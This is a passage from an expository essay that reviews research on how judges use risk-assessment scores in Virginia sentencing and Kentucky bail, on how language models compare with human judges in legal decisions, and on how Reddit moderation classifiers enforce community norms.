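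In June 2011, a new Kentucky law recommended release without money bail for everyone at low or moderate risk. That covered about 90% of cases, although judges had been granting such release in only 32%. Albright calculates that a cut-off of about 4 points on the risk score would have matched what judges were already doing, but the state set it at 14.

### Sentencing in Virginia

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crimes. To free up prison beds, it set a goal of keeping 25% of nonviolent offenders out of jail or prison, and its sentencing commission designed a risk score to select them. Virginia began using the score statewide in July 2002 for people convicted of drug offences, larceny or fraud. If a defendant scored in the lowest quarter, the judge got a worksheet with a box ticked to recommend "diversion", meaning probation or another lighter punishment,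 but could ignore the recommendation.

Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants just above the risk-score cut-off with those just below it, who were recommended for diversion. The two groups were otherwise very similar, so a jump in sentences at the cut-off should be due to the recommendation. Those just above it were 6 percentage points more likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Judges clearly paid attention to the recommendations, but they followed only 44% of them and also diverted 16% of the scored defendants who had none.

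To estimate the overall effect, the researchers compared changes in sentencing for eligible defendants with changes for defendants the tool didn't cover. Incarceration of nonviolent offenders did not fall. Judges seem to have treated a blank box as advice too, so high scorers got heavier sentences while low scorers got lighter ones. These changes didn't clearly reduce crime either. The main estimate was a rise of about one percentage point in new felony convictions within three years, and most other measures showed no significant change.

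Virginia's separate risk score for sex offenders could only make the recommended sentencing range harsher, by raising its upper limit by 50%, 100% or 300%. Yet sentences for rape fell by about 24% after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that judges felt safer being lenient when they could point to a low score if something went wrong, and several judges told them so.

The nonviolent score also conflicted with the courts' long-standing view that young people deserve leniency because they are less mature and so less to blame. Young people do reoffend more, and the score added 13 points for being under 30 but only 9 for five or more earlier spells in jail or prison. Virginia's judges largely kept to the courts' traditional view. Defendants under 23 were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to get diversion than older defendants with the same score and guideline sentence. The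 tool still raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, but the increase was 15 percentage points in a simulation where judges always followed the recommendations. In the version they published in 2024, Stevenson and Doleac conclude that strict adherence would have meant less incarceration overall but longer sentences for the young.

Race was not an input to the risk score, but white defendants were 11 percentage points more likely to be classified as low risk than Black defendants with the same guideline sentence. The two largest reasons were differences in earlier incarceration and employment. Even so, the racial gap in sentences did not measurably change across the state, perhaps because judges had already been treating Black defendants more harshly. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a 12% increase in Black defendants' sentences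 relative to white defendants'. Among the judges who responded most to the cut-off, Black defendants' sentences rose by about 17% relative to white defendants', partly because these judges were more willing to be lenient toward white defendants with high scores.

Judges' interest in the tool soon faded. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, and in most later periods it was too small to distinguish from zero. The share of low-risk defendants who got diversion fell from 45–50% in the early years to 35–40% in the later ones. One judge compared using the tool to going to a psychic. In a statewide survey, half the judges said they always or almost always considered the score, while 38% said they relied mainly on their experience.

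Garrett and Monahan complain in *Judging Risk* that debates about whether risk tools are valid or biased have largely neglected how officials use them. In Virginia, officials' use of the tools varied enough to create a new kind of disparity. Scoring just below the cut-off could help a defendant in one courtroom but not in another. Only about 70% of defendants who appeared eligible had a score, and officials were less likely to fill in the risk assessment form when a plea deal had already fixed the sentence.

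### Bail in Kentucky

Kentucky's courts already used risk levels before the 2011 law. The law did not change how officers calculated them, so Albright could study the effect of adding a recommendation to an existing prediction. The data covered about 131,000 cases, from three months before the law to two years after it. Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the trend for high-risk defendants, who got no recommendation.

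The law also required judges to consider the risk level, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using it in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes an increase of 30 to 40% to the recommendation itself in cases near the cut-off.

Most judges learned nothing new about the defendant from the recommendation, so better prediction can't explain that increase. Albright thinks the recommendation made leniency less risky for the judge. If a released defendant commits a crime, the judge can say that the state recommended release. This resembles the explanation that judges in Virginia gave for shorter rape sentences. But judges might also have released more people out of respect for what the legislature wanted, and it is hard to distinguish the two motives using the bail data.

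Kentucky's law had a much larger effect on average decisions than Virginia's tool, but it didn't make judges follow one rule. If about a third of low- and moderate-risk defendants had been released without money bail, a 50% increase would bring the share to about half. Judges would still have rejected the recommendation in the other half of cases, and to do so they only had to give a brief reason over the phone, such as "flight risk".

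Judges in different parts of the state also responded differently. Stevenson and Doleac report that earlier studies of pretrial risk scores, by Stevenson and by Albright, found that racial gaps widened after courts adopted the scores, largely because some regions used them more than others. This can happen even if no judge treats Black and white defendants differently. Suppose one county has 900 white and 100 Black defendants, another has 500 of each, and both release 30% of defendants without money bail. A new recommendation raises the rate to 60% in the first county and 40% in the second. Across both counties, 53% of white defendants and 43% of Black defendants are now released this way. The rates were equal before, but they now differ by about 10 points between races and 20 points between counties.

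### One tool, many judges

*What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) measured how much judges differ in following the same kind of advice. When the tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges' age, previous occupation and area helped predict who would follow it, but their observed characteristics left half of the variation unexplained.

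Judges who often followed the advice released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, yet the defendants assigned to the two groups did not differ in recidivism. If the defendants were otherwise similar, the stricter judges were jailing many people without improving public safety.

Anwar and colleagues found smaller racial disparities in detention among judges who followed the advice more often, whereas in Virginia disparities grew among the judges who responded most. The two results are compatible. Anwar and colleagues looked at recommendations to release, and a judge who accepts nearly all of those leaves little room for disparity among the defendants who receive them. Virginia's most responsive judges also seem to have become harsher toward defendants without a recommendation, who were disproportionately Black.

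### Why judges override the score

A judge who rejects a recommendation may have information that the tool doesn't use, may have a different aim, or may be making a mistake. The evidence from Virginia and Kentucky suggests self-protection as a fourth possible explanation. Only some of these overrides deserve respect, and a count of overrides doesn't show which ones.

Researchers can try to tell knowledge from error by checking whether released defendants go on to offend. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that nobody can observe what a jailed defendant would have done if released. They also note that the decision may have other purposes, so a sentence that looks like a bad prediction may be a deliberate choice to show mercy. This second problem is smaller at bail hearings where judges may legally consider only the risk of flight or rearrest.

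In an influential 2018 study of bail hearings, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues compared strict and lenient judges to whom courts had assigned cases at random. The extra people whom the strict judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. If the strict judges had merely set a lower cut-off for risk, those extra people would have been the riskiest of the defendants whom lenient judges released. It is therefore hard to explain whom the strict judges jailed by a different view of liberty and safety alone.

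Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Even a model trained to imitate the judges did better than the judges, probably because it copied their usual reasoning without the random variation.

Virginia's experience casts doubt on the size of those gains. Stevenson and Doleac argue that some of the apparent errors judges make in such studies are really leniency toward the young, and they expect judges to show the same leniency at bail hearings, whatever the law says. Later work with the data Kleinberg used supports a more modest conclusion. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, Ashesh Rambachan estimated in 2024 that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing those judges' mistaken decisions with an algorithm's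 was a clear improvement, but whether replacing every decision was better depended on what bail was meant to achieve.

Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang came closest to separating judges' knowledge from their errors. Their 2025 study, which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarize, covered 62 judges and also relied on random assignment. Some judges did better than the algorithm's recommendations. The researchers searched the case reports for facts the algorithm had not used, to see which ones the better and worse judges seemed to act on. The better judges were less likely to release defendants in cases with aggravating circumstances or a charge of violence against an adult. The worse judges were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, although such an address did little to predict misconduct.

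Judges in both groups considered more than the score, and both groups could have given plausible reasons for doing so. Only the defendants' later conduct showed which group's reasons were good. With just 62 judges, the facts that distinguished the groups may not do so elsewhere, but the method improves on counting overrides.

In a different test, Stevenson and Doleac built their own risk score for Virginia and found that it did not predict which recommendations judges would reject, so there was no sign that judges were correcting the official score with better information about risk. However, their score used much the same kind of recorded information as the official one, so it could not reflect anything a judge learned from a probation report or a conversation in court, similar to the unrecorded details that explained the odd bail decisions in Texas.

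There is better evidence that judges held different values, because they were less likely to punish young defendants even though youth raised the predicted risk. A judge who wrongly thought young people less dangerous would behave the same way, but the long tradition of leniency toward them makes a difference in aims more likely. There is also a strong case that this leniency is legitimate variation, since it rests on a recognized reason and Virginia's guidelines were voluntary. Harsher treatment of Black defendants is much harder to defend. Among defendants who did not qualify for a diversion recommendation, judges were about 3 percentage points less likely to divert Black defendants than white defendants with the same score and guideline sentence.

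Judges' reasons may also change. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) notes that most studies of how judges respond to algorithms treat the tendency to follow advice as a fixed trait of each judge. The decline in Virginia suggests that this tendency can change over time, and a judge who stops using a tool after two years may have learned something about it.

### The randomized trial

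A stronger way to measure a tool's effect is to randomly choose which cases come with a score. Kosuke Imai and colleagues reported the first such field trial in 2023, and Eli Ben-Michael and colleagues published a further analysis in 2025. The trial covered 1,891 cases and tested the Public Safety Assessment, a widely used score based on nine factors. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that judges who saw the score followed its recommendations 70% of the time. Those judges were no better or worse at predicting who would reoffend than judges without the score, across race and gender.

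The 70% figure overstates the tool's influence, because judges without the score would have made many of the same decisions. The trial may also have been too small to detect modest effects. About 30% of defendants had the main outcomes the researchers tracked. If half the cases came with a score, chance alone could easily produce a 4-point difference between the two halves.

In this trial, following the tool more closely might not have helped. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the recommendations alone were less accurate than the judges' own decisions and would have led to cash bail unnecessarily often. Anwar and colleagues found the reverse pattern, with judges who followed the advice releasing more people without reducing safety. Whether a judge is wrong to override a tool depends on the tool and where its designers set the cut-off.

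Older reviews were more encouraging. A 2019 analysis of 22 observational studies found that risk tools cut the odds of incarceration by 37%, enough to lower a 50% rate to about 39%. But more than half of those studies had a serious risk of bias. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from later evidence that the effects so far have been modest at most.

### Did one score produce one standard?

Most of this research measures average decisions, accuracy or racial gaps, and average decisions can change a great deal while judges differ from each other as much as before. A direct test would compare how much judges differ with and without the score, as Yang did for federal sentencing before and after the guidelines became advisory. No one has yet done this well for risk scores, so there is little evidence that they made judges more uniform.

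Most of the indirect evidence suggests that risk scores did not make sentencing and bail more uniform. Judges had the same scores and cut-offs but gave them very different weight, and many in effect kept their own cut-offs. Having a common starting point may have made judges' approach slightly more consistent, but consistent outcomes also required them to accept the value judgment behind the recommendation.

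States could have required judges to follow the score. In Virginia, that would have made sentences for nonviolent offenders much more uniform, but they would have depended on a score in which being 22 counted against a defendant more than having been to prison five times.

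## What changes when a language model makes the judgment?

A risk score gives a judge one number, whereas a language model can read the file, choose a result and write the reasons, so a court could let it make the decision. Courts have not gone that far, but AI is already part of legal work. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports on an April 2026 lecture by the law professor Eric Posner, who cited surveys in which most US federal judges said they used AI tools in some way. He also noted that the American Arbitration Association had developed an AI platform for settling private disputes.

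Suppose a court gave Bob's theft file to one model 100 times. Differences among the 100 sentences would be variation between runs. If the court gave the file to five different models, differences among their sentences would be variation between models. If 100 judges sentenced Bob, differences among their sentences would be human variation, which the court would lose by switching to a model. A model can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. If one model always gave Bob nine months and another always gave him six, neither would vary between runs, but their sentences would differ by three months.

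### A war crimes appeal

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges. The judges heard a simulated appeal by a military chief convicted of helping an army that committed war crimes. They had to decide whether the prosecution needed to prove that he had "specifically directed" his help toward the crimes.

Spamann and Klöhn varied the precedent and the defendant's character. Some judges received an earlier appeal decision that required no such proof, which favored upholding the conviction, and others received one that required it. The defendant either regretted the violence and later worked for reconciliation, or ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. The researchers treated his character as legally irrelevant to his guilt.

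OpenAI's GPT-4o decided each of the four versions 25 times. When the precedent favored conviction and the defendant was remorseful, GPT-4o upheld the conviction every time, while only 40% of the judges did. When the defendant had no remorse and the precedent was the same, all the judges upheld the conviction, and GPT-4o did so in 24 of 25 runs. Overall, the defendant's character influenced the judges, but the precedent had no clear effect on them. The opposite was true of GPT-4o and of 91 law students in a later version of the experiment.

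GPT-4o was still far from applying precedent mechanically, since Posner and Saran's figures imply that it upheld about three-quarters of the convictions even when the precedent favored reversal. The precedents were persuasive rather than binding, so a judge who departed from one did not necessarily break the law. Some of the judges' decisions were simply mistakes, since three of the 31 judges reversed the conviction after giving reasons for upholding it.

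Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges. They told it that real judges respond to sympathy, but the defendant's character still had no measurable effect. They told it to reason as a legal realist, someone who thinks judges do and should consider the moral and practical results of a decision, but it still upheld the conviction and offered policy reasons. When they asked how 25 federal judges would vote, it predicted 17 or 18 votes to uphold in all four versions of the case. A court could not have learned the judges' range of views by asking GPT-4o to predict their votes.

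In 12 of 14 reruns with other models or settings, the results were closer to the students' than to the judges'. Google's Gemini 3 Pro followed precedent and ignored sympathy, and its rate of upholding convictions differed from the judges' by about 60 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for GPT-4o. Some models did respond to the defendant's character. Posner and Saran suggest that GPT-4o missed cues about character because it worked from summaries, but a difference between the models seems a better explanation. By their own account, the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full.

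Posner and Saran doubt that GPT-4o was the better judge, because that would imply that law students are better judges than professionals. But students may make poor judges because they can't manage a trial or foresee what a ruling will do, and the experiment tested neither ability.

### A car accident in two states

A war crimes appeal is an unusual case, so Posner and Saran (2026) turned to an ordinary one in *Silicon Formalism*. Daniel Klerman and Spamann had given 61 federal judges a dispute about a woman badly injured in a car her friend was driving. Her pain and other non-economic losses came to $750,000. Kansas law then capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska had no cap. The judges had to decide which state's law applied.

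The experiment had three variables. The court was in either Wyoming or South Dakota, where the driver had moved after the accident. The accident happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and the driver and passenger both lived in the other state at the time. Details such as a job as a paramedic or a drug dealer made either the passenger or the driver more sympathetic.

Wyoming's clear rule applies the law of the place of the accident. South Dakota's looser standard applies the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which Klerman and Spamann took to mean the state where both people lived. They counted a decision as following the law if it matched the Wyoming rule or their interpretation of the South Dakota standard. Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 the same materials in a total of 200 runs.

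| Court | Accident | Shared home | Expected law | Judges who applied it | GPT-5 runs that applied it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wyoming | Kansas | Nebraska | Kansas | 3 of 5 | 50 of 50 |
| Wyoming | Nebraska | Kansas | Nebraska | 7 of 8 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Kansas | Nebraska | Nebraska | 16 of 25 | 50 of 50 |
| South Dakota | Nebraska | Kansas | Kansas | 6 of 23 | 50 of 50 |

By this definition, GPT-5 followed the law in 100% of runs, and the judges did so in 52% of cases. Sympathy had no statistically significant effect on either.

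The 52% depends heavily on South Dakota, which accounted for 48 of the 61 judges. Under Wyoming's clear rule, 10 of the 13 judges (77%) gave the expected answer, which is much better though still worse than GPT-5, and the sample is small. The judges also had only 50 minutes and no clerks.

### Were the judges' departures errors?

Posner and Saran themselves doubt that South Dakota's standard has only one right answer. Under that standard, judges consider where the injury and the conduct took place, where the parties lived and where their relationship was centered. The official commentary says that a shared home state is "likely" to matter most for damages, which allows exceptions. One judge seems to have used the discretion that a standard gives, choosing Kansas because the accident, the car rental and the medical treatment all took place there.

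Other departures were clearly mistakes. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who gave the unexpected answer, 14 wrote that the two people lived in different states. They were counting the driver's later move, although the test depends on where people lived at the time of the accident. At most 12 of the departures could therefore have been sound uses of discretion. Counting all 12 as lawful would raise the judges' score from 52% to 72%, but GPT-5 would still be well ahead.

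Some judges may also have thought the cap unjust. The judges applied it in 31% of cases, although it was the expected answer in 46%. The two Wyoming judges who avoided the cap when they were expected to apply it both cited a public policy exception. Disliking caps is a respectable view, and 14 state supreme courts have struck down caps on such damages. But a judge who acts on that view under Wyoming's rule has a relevant reason and doubtful authority, while South Dakota's standard arguably provides both the reason and the authority. The evidence that judges generally disliked caps is also thin, because the pattern was not statistically significant and 9 of 25 South Dakota judges chose the capped law when the expected answer was the uncapped one.

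GPT-5's perfect score can be a fault in South Dakota. If the standard allows more than one answer, a model that chooses the law of the shared home state in all 100 runs has in effect turned the standard into a rule. That would make the law more predictable, but nobody with authority over it would have decided to change it.

Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100%, GPT-4o 90% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 75%. GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent, applying the law of the shared home state every time, but it scored only 50% because that was always the expected answer in South Dakota but never in Wyoming. The newest models in either experiment, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, date from 2025, so their strictness may not carry over to models released in 2026.

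### Law or justice, but not a balance

Both of these experiments asked for a yes-or-no answer, and the designers considered one of the two answers lawful. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) looked at cases where a rule conflicts with a fair result. In six experiments with about 50,000 decisions, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges.

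The people tended to balance law and justice, but the models did not. When Katz and Zamir told the models to follow the law, the models largely ignored justice, and when told to decide by justice, they disregarded the legal rules. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Asking the models to consider sympathy, or to predict what judges would do, made them somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than the people.

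Suppose a lease allows eviction for late rent, and a tenant pays two days late because she was in the hospital. A human judge might excuse this delay but not a second one. A model that considers only the lease would evict her, while one that considers only fairness might excuse her no matter how often she paid late. Aristotle's *epieikeia* (equity) requires someone who takes the rule seriously and can also see why it goes wrong in this case. Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law* describes an experiment in which people sometimes waived contractual rights or shared a loss when the other party was in real hardship, whereas GPT-4o almost never agreed to share the loss.

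Katz and Zamir also found much less noise in the models' decisions than in people's. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on sentencing in two fictional criminal cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences again varied much less, and they were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that the models are therefore closer to any plausible right answer.

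A model can be closer to the judges' average sentence than the judges are on average, and still be less accurate. Suppose five judges give sentences of 4, 6, 8, 10 and 12 years, for an average of 8, and a model always gives 6. The model is 2 years from the average, while the judges are 2.4 years from it on average. But if the right sentence is 12 years, the model is off by 6 years and the judges by only 4 on average. As the error equation implies, less scatter reduces error only if it doesn't come with too much bias.

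Models can agree closely on an answer that most people would not give. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) compared people and models on 25 questions about what is reasonable and found that people's answers varied far more. On a question about immigrant detention, a model's answer was higher than a person's in about 94% of random pairings.

Agreement is more reassuring when researchers can check it against a known answer, as they can for a contract term but not for a theft sentence. In *Generative Gap Filling*, Arbel and Hoffman (2026) hid a negotiated term in real contracts and asked lay readers, practicing lawyers and language models to predict it. Lay readers were right about half the time, lawyers 59% of the time and models 88%. Different models, with differently worded instructions, kept giving the same answer, and it was usually correct. Their accuracy fell to about 60% when the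 parties had agreed on something unusual, although they still did better than people. This suggests that a court relying on models should take more care when the parties had an unusual arrangement in mind.

### The same question asked twice

Models are less consistent on hard legal questions. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, summarized 500 US federal appeals in which the judges had split two to one. They gave each summary to each of three models 20 times, with identical wording and the settings that allow the least randomness. They called a model unstable on a question if it did not favor the same party in all 20 runs.

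Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. The measure is strict, since a split of 19 to 1 counts as much as one of 10 to 10. A legal expert compared pairs of opposite answers from the same model and found the legal analysis sound in all of them. The two answers in each pair differed in how they weighed the arguments. One case depended on whether a limit on commercial speech was "no more extensive than is necessary", and the models concluded that it was in some runs and that it wasn't in others.

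These models are old. A newer one, GPT-5, gave the same answer every time it decided the same version of the accident case. But that case came with a clear rule or a strong hint from precedent, while the 500 appeals had divided experienced judges. National Law Review's *Same Question, Different Answers* (2025) suggests that consistency depends heavily on difficulty. It reports that, over 1,000 runs per task, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 were consistent 97 to 100% of the time on multiple-choice questions about legal knowledge, but 17 to 61% of the time on complex legal analysis. The lower figures count two answers as consistent only if both the reasoning and the conclusion match, so they overstate how often the result would change.

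*Same Question, Different Answers* also distinguishes this instability from human inconsistency, which tends to follow patterns such as a judge's politics or fatigue. Variation between a model's runs looks random, so a defendant who gets the worse result can't blame prejudice, but nobody can give him a reason for the difference either. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme compare the models to James Shull, a judge whom Virginia's highest court removed for settling a child custody dispute with a coin toss. Posner accepts that some cases are close enough to go either way, but he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it".

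A court could remove most variation between runs by asking the model 20 times and using the majority answer. But if 11 runs favored the landlord and 9 favored the tenant, the majority answer would hide how close the result was. It would be better to report the split and send the case to a judge, because a nearly even split suggests that the law or the facts leave room for disagreement. Such a split can also come from confusion, so the judge would still need to read the reasons on both sides.

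### Choosing a model means choosing a legal philosophy

Differences between models can be much larger than differences between runs. *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a study by Rizner and Matthew Krzus of 158,388 decisions by five AI models. The models advised someone who had contracted to do something and then received a better offer. That person would profit from breaking the contract, even after fully compensating the other party.

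GPT-5 recommended breaking the contract 100% of the time, Gemini Pro 71.3% and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. The models gave different advice even though all five correctly calculated that breach became worthwhile at about $2,001.

Legal scholars have had the same disagreement for more than a century. Oliver Wendell Holmes argued that a duty to keep a contract means only that you must pay damages if you break it. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin objects that deliberate breach wrongs the other party in a way that money can't repair. A small business that asked GPT-5 for advice would get something close to Holmes's view, and one that asked Claude Opus 4.1 would get something closer to Shiffrin's. The businesses might not realize that they had taken a side by choosing a model.

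Telling the models to act as the client's attorney raised Claude Opus 4.1's rate of recommending breach by 24.4 percentage points, lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 21 points and left GPT-5's at 100%, so the instruction didn't produce a common standard.

Rizner works for Filevine, the legal software company that issued the study as a working paper. Filevine sells AI tools to lawyers and may gain if customers believe that choosing a model takes expertise. The study also covers only one kind of contract dispute, so the 96-point gap may not be typical of legal questions. On the split appeals, pairs of models agreed with each other 70 to 79% of the time.

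Still, other researchers have found similar differences when using models to grade other AI systems' work. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a model agreed with its own earlier verdict 86% of the time, while different models agreed with each other 76% of the time. *MÖVE* (2026), a set of tests for German public agencies, found two to four times as much variation between models as between runs. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), rephrasing the instructions also cut agreement from 0.89 to 0.24, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. But grading an AI's answer differs from deciding a case, and GPT-5's results in the accident case did not change when Posner and Saran reworded its instructions.

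Rizner recommends that lawyers disclose which model they used and that parties name a "model of record" in advance. Arbel and Hoffman similarly propose "Choice of Model" clauses in contracts. Naming a model in advance could work well for two companies that know what they are agreeing to. A defendant like Bob never agrees to a model, so someone with authority over sentencing would have to choose it for him. In practice, whoever buys the court's software might make that choice.

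Replacing a model can also change the law without anyone intending it. If a Wyoming court had used GPT-4.1 for cases like the car accident and then switched to GPT-5, every result would have reversed. That switch would have corrected an error. But on a disputed question, such as whether a deliberate breach is wrong, people whose cases were decided before and after a switch would get different answers, and the court could give them no reason for the difference.

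### When everyone uses the same model

If every court used the same model, differences between models would no longer affect anyone's case. The drawback is what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same system or on systems with shared parts.

Suppose five employers each turn away 20% of qualified applicants by mistake. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all five reject the same qualified applicant is 0.2⁵, or about 3 in 10,000. If they all use one model that makes the same mistakes every time, the chance is 2,000 in 10,000. Each employer's error rate is unchanged, and the employers are now perfectly consistent with one another, but a fifth of qualified applicants can't get a job from any of them.

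Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, call this outcome homogenization and warn that it could shut the same people or groups out of a whole area of life. In their tests, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. Results were mixed for systems built on a shared foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, and depended largely on how developers adapted it. Two courts could therefore license the same model and still get somewhat different decisions.

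Monoculture can lower the overall quality of decisions even when the shared model is more accurate than the people it replaces. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a model of hiring. As a simplified example, suppose a human recruiter recognizes an outstanding candidate 60% of the time and an algorithm does so 70% of the time. If two firms use separate recruiters whose mistakes are independent, at least one will recognize the candidate 84% of the time, because both miss her only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time. If both firms use the algorithm, they recognize her only 70% of the time, because they make the same mistakes.

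Later work suggests that the overall loss is often small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates an upper limit on the loss in one kind of hiring market and finds no grave risk to total welfare. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) argues that the loss is modest when firms can choose sensibly whether to adopt the shared system. It adds that firms could share an ensemble, which combines the estimates of many algorithms. In its simulations, a shared ensemble did slightly better than separate algorithms, and both did better than a single shared algorithm.

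Those results concern total welfare, which can be high even when one unlucky applicant is rejected everywhere. They also assume that some candidates really are better and that the algorithms are estimating which ones. An ensemble is a good way to reduce errors in these estimates. It helps much less when judges differ because one gives more weight to mercy and another to public safety, since combining their views produces a compromise that neither may hold.

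Criminal defendants can appeal, which is useful partly because someone else looks at the case. If the trial judge and the appeal court both rely on the same model, the appeal is likely to repeat the trial judge's mistakes, much as a second firm using the same hiring model overlooks the same candidate.

Using models from different companies would help only where their judgments differ. On the split federal appeals, the three models agreed with one another far more often than with the courts, matching the courts' decisions only 46 to 54% of the time. The models may have shared a mistake, or the summaries may have biased them all in the same direction. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of European human rights cases, found that three models grading legal reasoning agreed with each other far more than human annotators did, but their grades followed a shared pattern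 that didn't reflect the annotators' judgment.

*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) shows a reasonable view disappearing this way. Three human examiners and 26 language models graded essays from Thailand's bar exam. People and models largely agreed where the grading rules were explicit. When the rules did not cover an issue, one examiner interpreted them in a coherent way that the other two did not share, and none of the models reproduced that interpretation, whatever their size, price or maker.

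## Do content moderation and public administration raise the same problem?

Two judges in one country usually start from the same law, but moderators on Reddit often start from different rules. Reddit is a discussion site divided into communities called subreddits, each of which adds its own rules to the site-wide policies. Volunteers enforce these rules by removing posts and comments. If one subreddit removes a comment that another leaves up, the two groups may simply want different kinds of conversation. Benefits agencies are more like courts, because every office is supposed to apply the same law.

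### What moderators remove

Chandrasekharan, Samory and colleagues (2018), in *The Internet's Hidden Rules*, studied 2.8 million comments that moderators had removed from 100 large subreddits between May 2016 and March 2017. For each subreddit, they trained a classifier to tell removed comments from ones that had stayed up. They then ran all the removed comments through all 100 classifiers to estimate whether each community would have removed them, and grouped subreddits whose classifiers tended to agree. Three researchers then read samples of the comments and identified which norms the comments had broken.

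Eight norms applied almost everywhere, meaning at least 96 of the 100 classifiers predicted removal. They included bans on racist and homophobic slurs, personal attacks and pornographic links. Another 21 norms were specific to groups of subreddits. For example, 22 subreddits, including r/science and r/AskHistorians, removed jokes and personal reactions. The last 15 were specific to single subreddits. Moderators of r/askscience removed theories that people remembered from high school, and those of r/AskReddit removed comments that cited Wikipedia, although no written rule forbade it.

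The classifiers were only moderately accurate, so these are rough estimates of what moderators would have done. Their average F1 score, which combines the share of removals a classifier catches with the share of its flags that are correct, was 71%. The researchers also couldn't identify the norm behind 32 of the 100 topics they examined. Surprisingly, only a group of three subreddits had a distinct norm against hostility toward Muslims and immigrants. That is weak evidence that the others tolerated it, since a classifier trained mostly on cruder insults could easily miss politely worded hostility.

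One of the eight nearly universal norms was a ban on abusing or criticizing moderators. Agreement among 96 communities doesn't make this norm a good one, because it protects the moderators who enforce it. Some communities also reject norms that nearly all others share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Anti-Social Behavior in Online Communities* (2022) notes that some subreddits explicitly permit vulgar or sexualized comments.

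### One classifier for many communities

Chandrasekharan and colleagues found norms against comments that only express thanks, such as "Thank you so much for sharing this," in groups covering 23 of the 100 subreddits they studied. Moderators there may see these polite comments as clutter in a long discussion.

Suppose those 23 subreddits remove every such comment, the other 77 remove none, and people post them equally often in all 100. A single classifier that isn't given the subreddit as input will estimate a 23% chance of removal for all of these comments and leave them up. That is right 77% of the time overall but wrong every time in the 23 subreddits. If its designer lowers the cut-off to 20%, it will remove the comments everywhere and be wrong in the other 77. The pooled deviation alert for two Chinese regions failed in much the same way.

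*Decoding the Rule Book* (Kim, Beniwal and colleagues, 2025) used data from the same period to compare classifiers trained separately for each subreddit with one trained on pooled comments. The separate classifiers had an average F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.73 for the pooled one. Pooling may not explain the whole gap, because the pooled classifier was trained on 60 subreddits and the test covered 97. Removed comments also made up half of the test data for both scores, but they make up only about 5% of comments on Reddit. At that rate, a classifier that correctly classifies 80% of each kind of comment will correctly flag 40 out of every 1,000 comments and wrongly flag 190.

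Giving a general model the written rules helped only somewhat. On r/fantasyfootball, ChatGPT scored 0.32 when it knew only the subreddit's name and 0.48 when it had the rules, while a classifier trained on the moderators' past decisions scored 0.82. Phrases such as "should I use" strongly predicted removal there, probably because the subreddit restricts questions about a person's own team. Someone reading the rules might not guess how strictly moderators enforce that restriction.

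Learning from past decisions is also risky because it copies the moderators' bad habits along with their good ones. Kim and colleagues used ChatGPT and Claude to generate 50 comments that mentioned a "mod" without blaming or criticizing moderators. Of 60 subreddit classifiers, 16 predicted that moderators would remove all 50. A community that installed such a classifier could ban any mention of its moderators, even if it had only meant to remove abuse.

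### Sending divisive cases to a panel

Moderators of the same community can disagree about a case, so knowing the community isn't always enough to decide it. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi et al., 2024) cites an audit in which pairs of moderators disagreed on 23% of comments. Usually only one moderator sees a case, so these disagreements go unnoticed.

The tool Venire picks out cases where moderators are likely to disagree and suggests that several of them vote. Its model is trained on the moderation log, which records who made each decision, and predicts how each member of the team would vote on a new comment. If it predicts that a share p of the team would remove the comment, the chance that two randomly chosen members disagree is about 2p(1 − p), which peaks at 50% when the team is evenly split.

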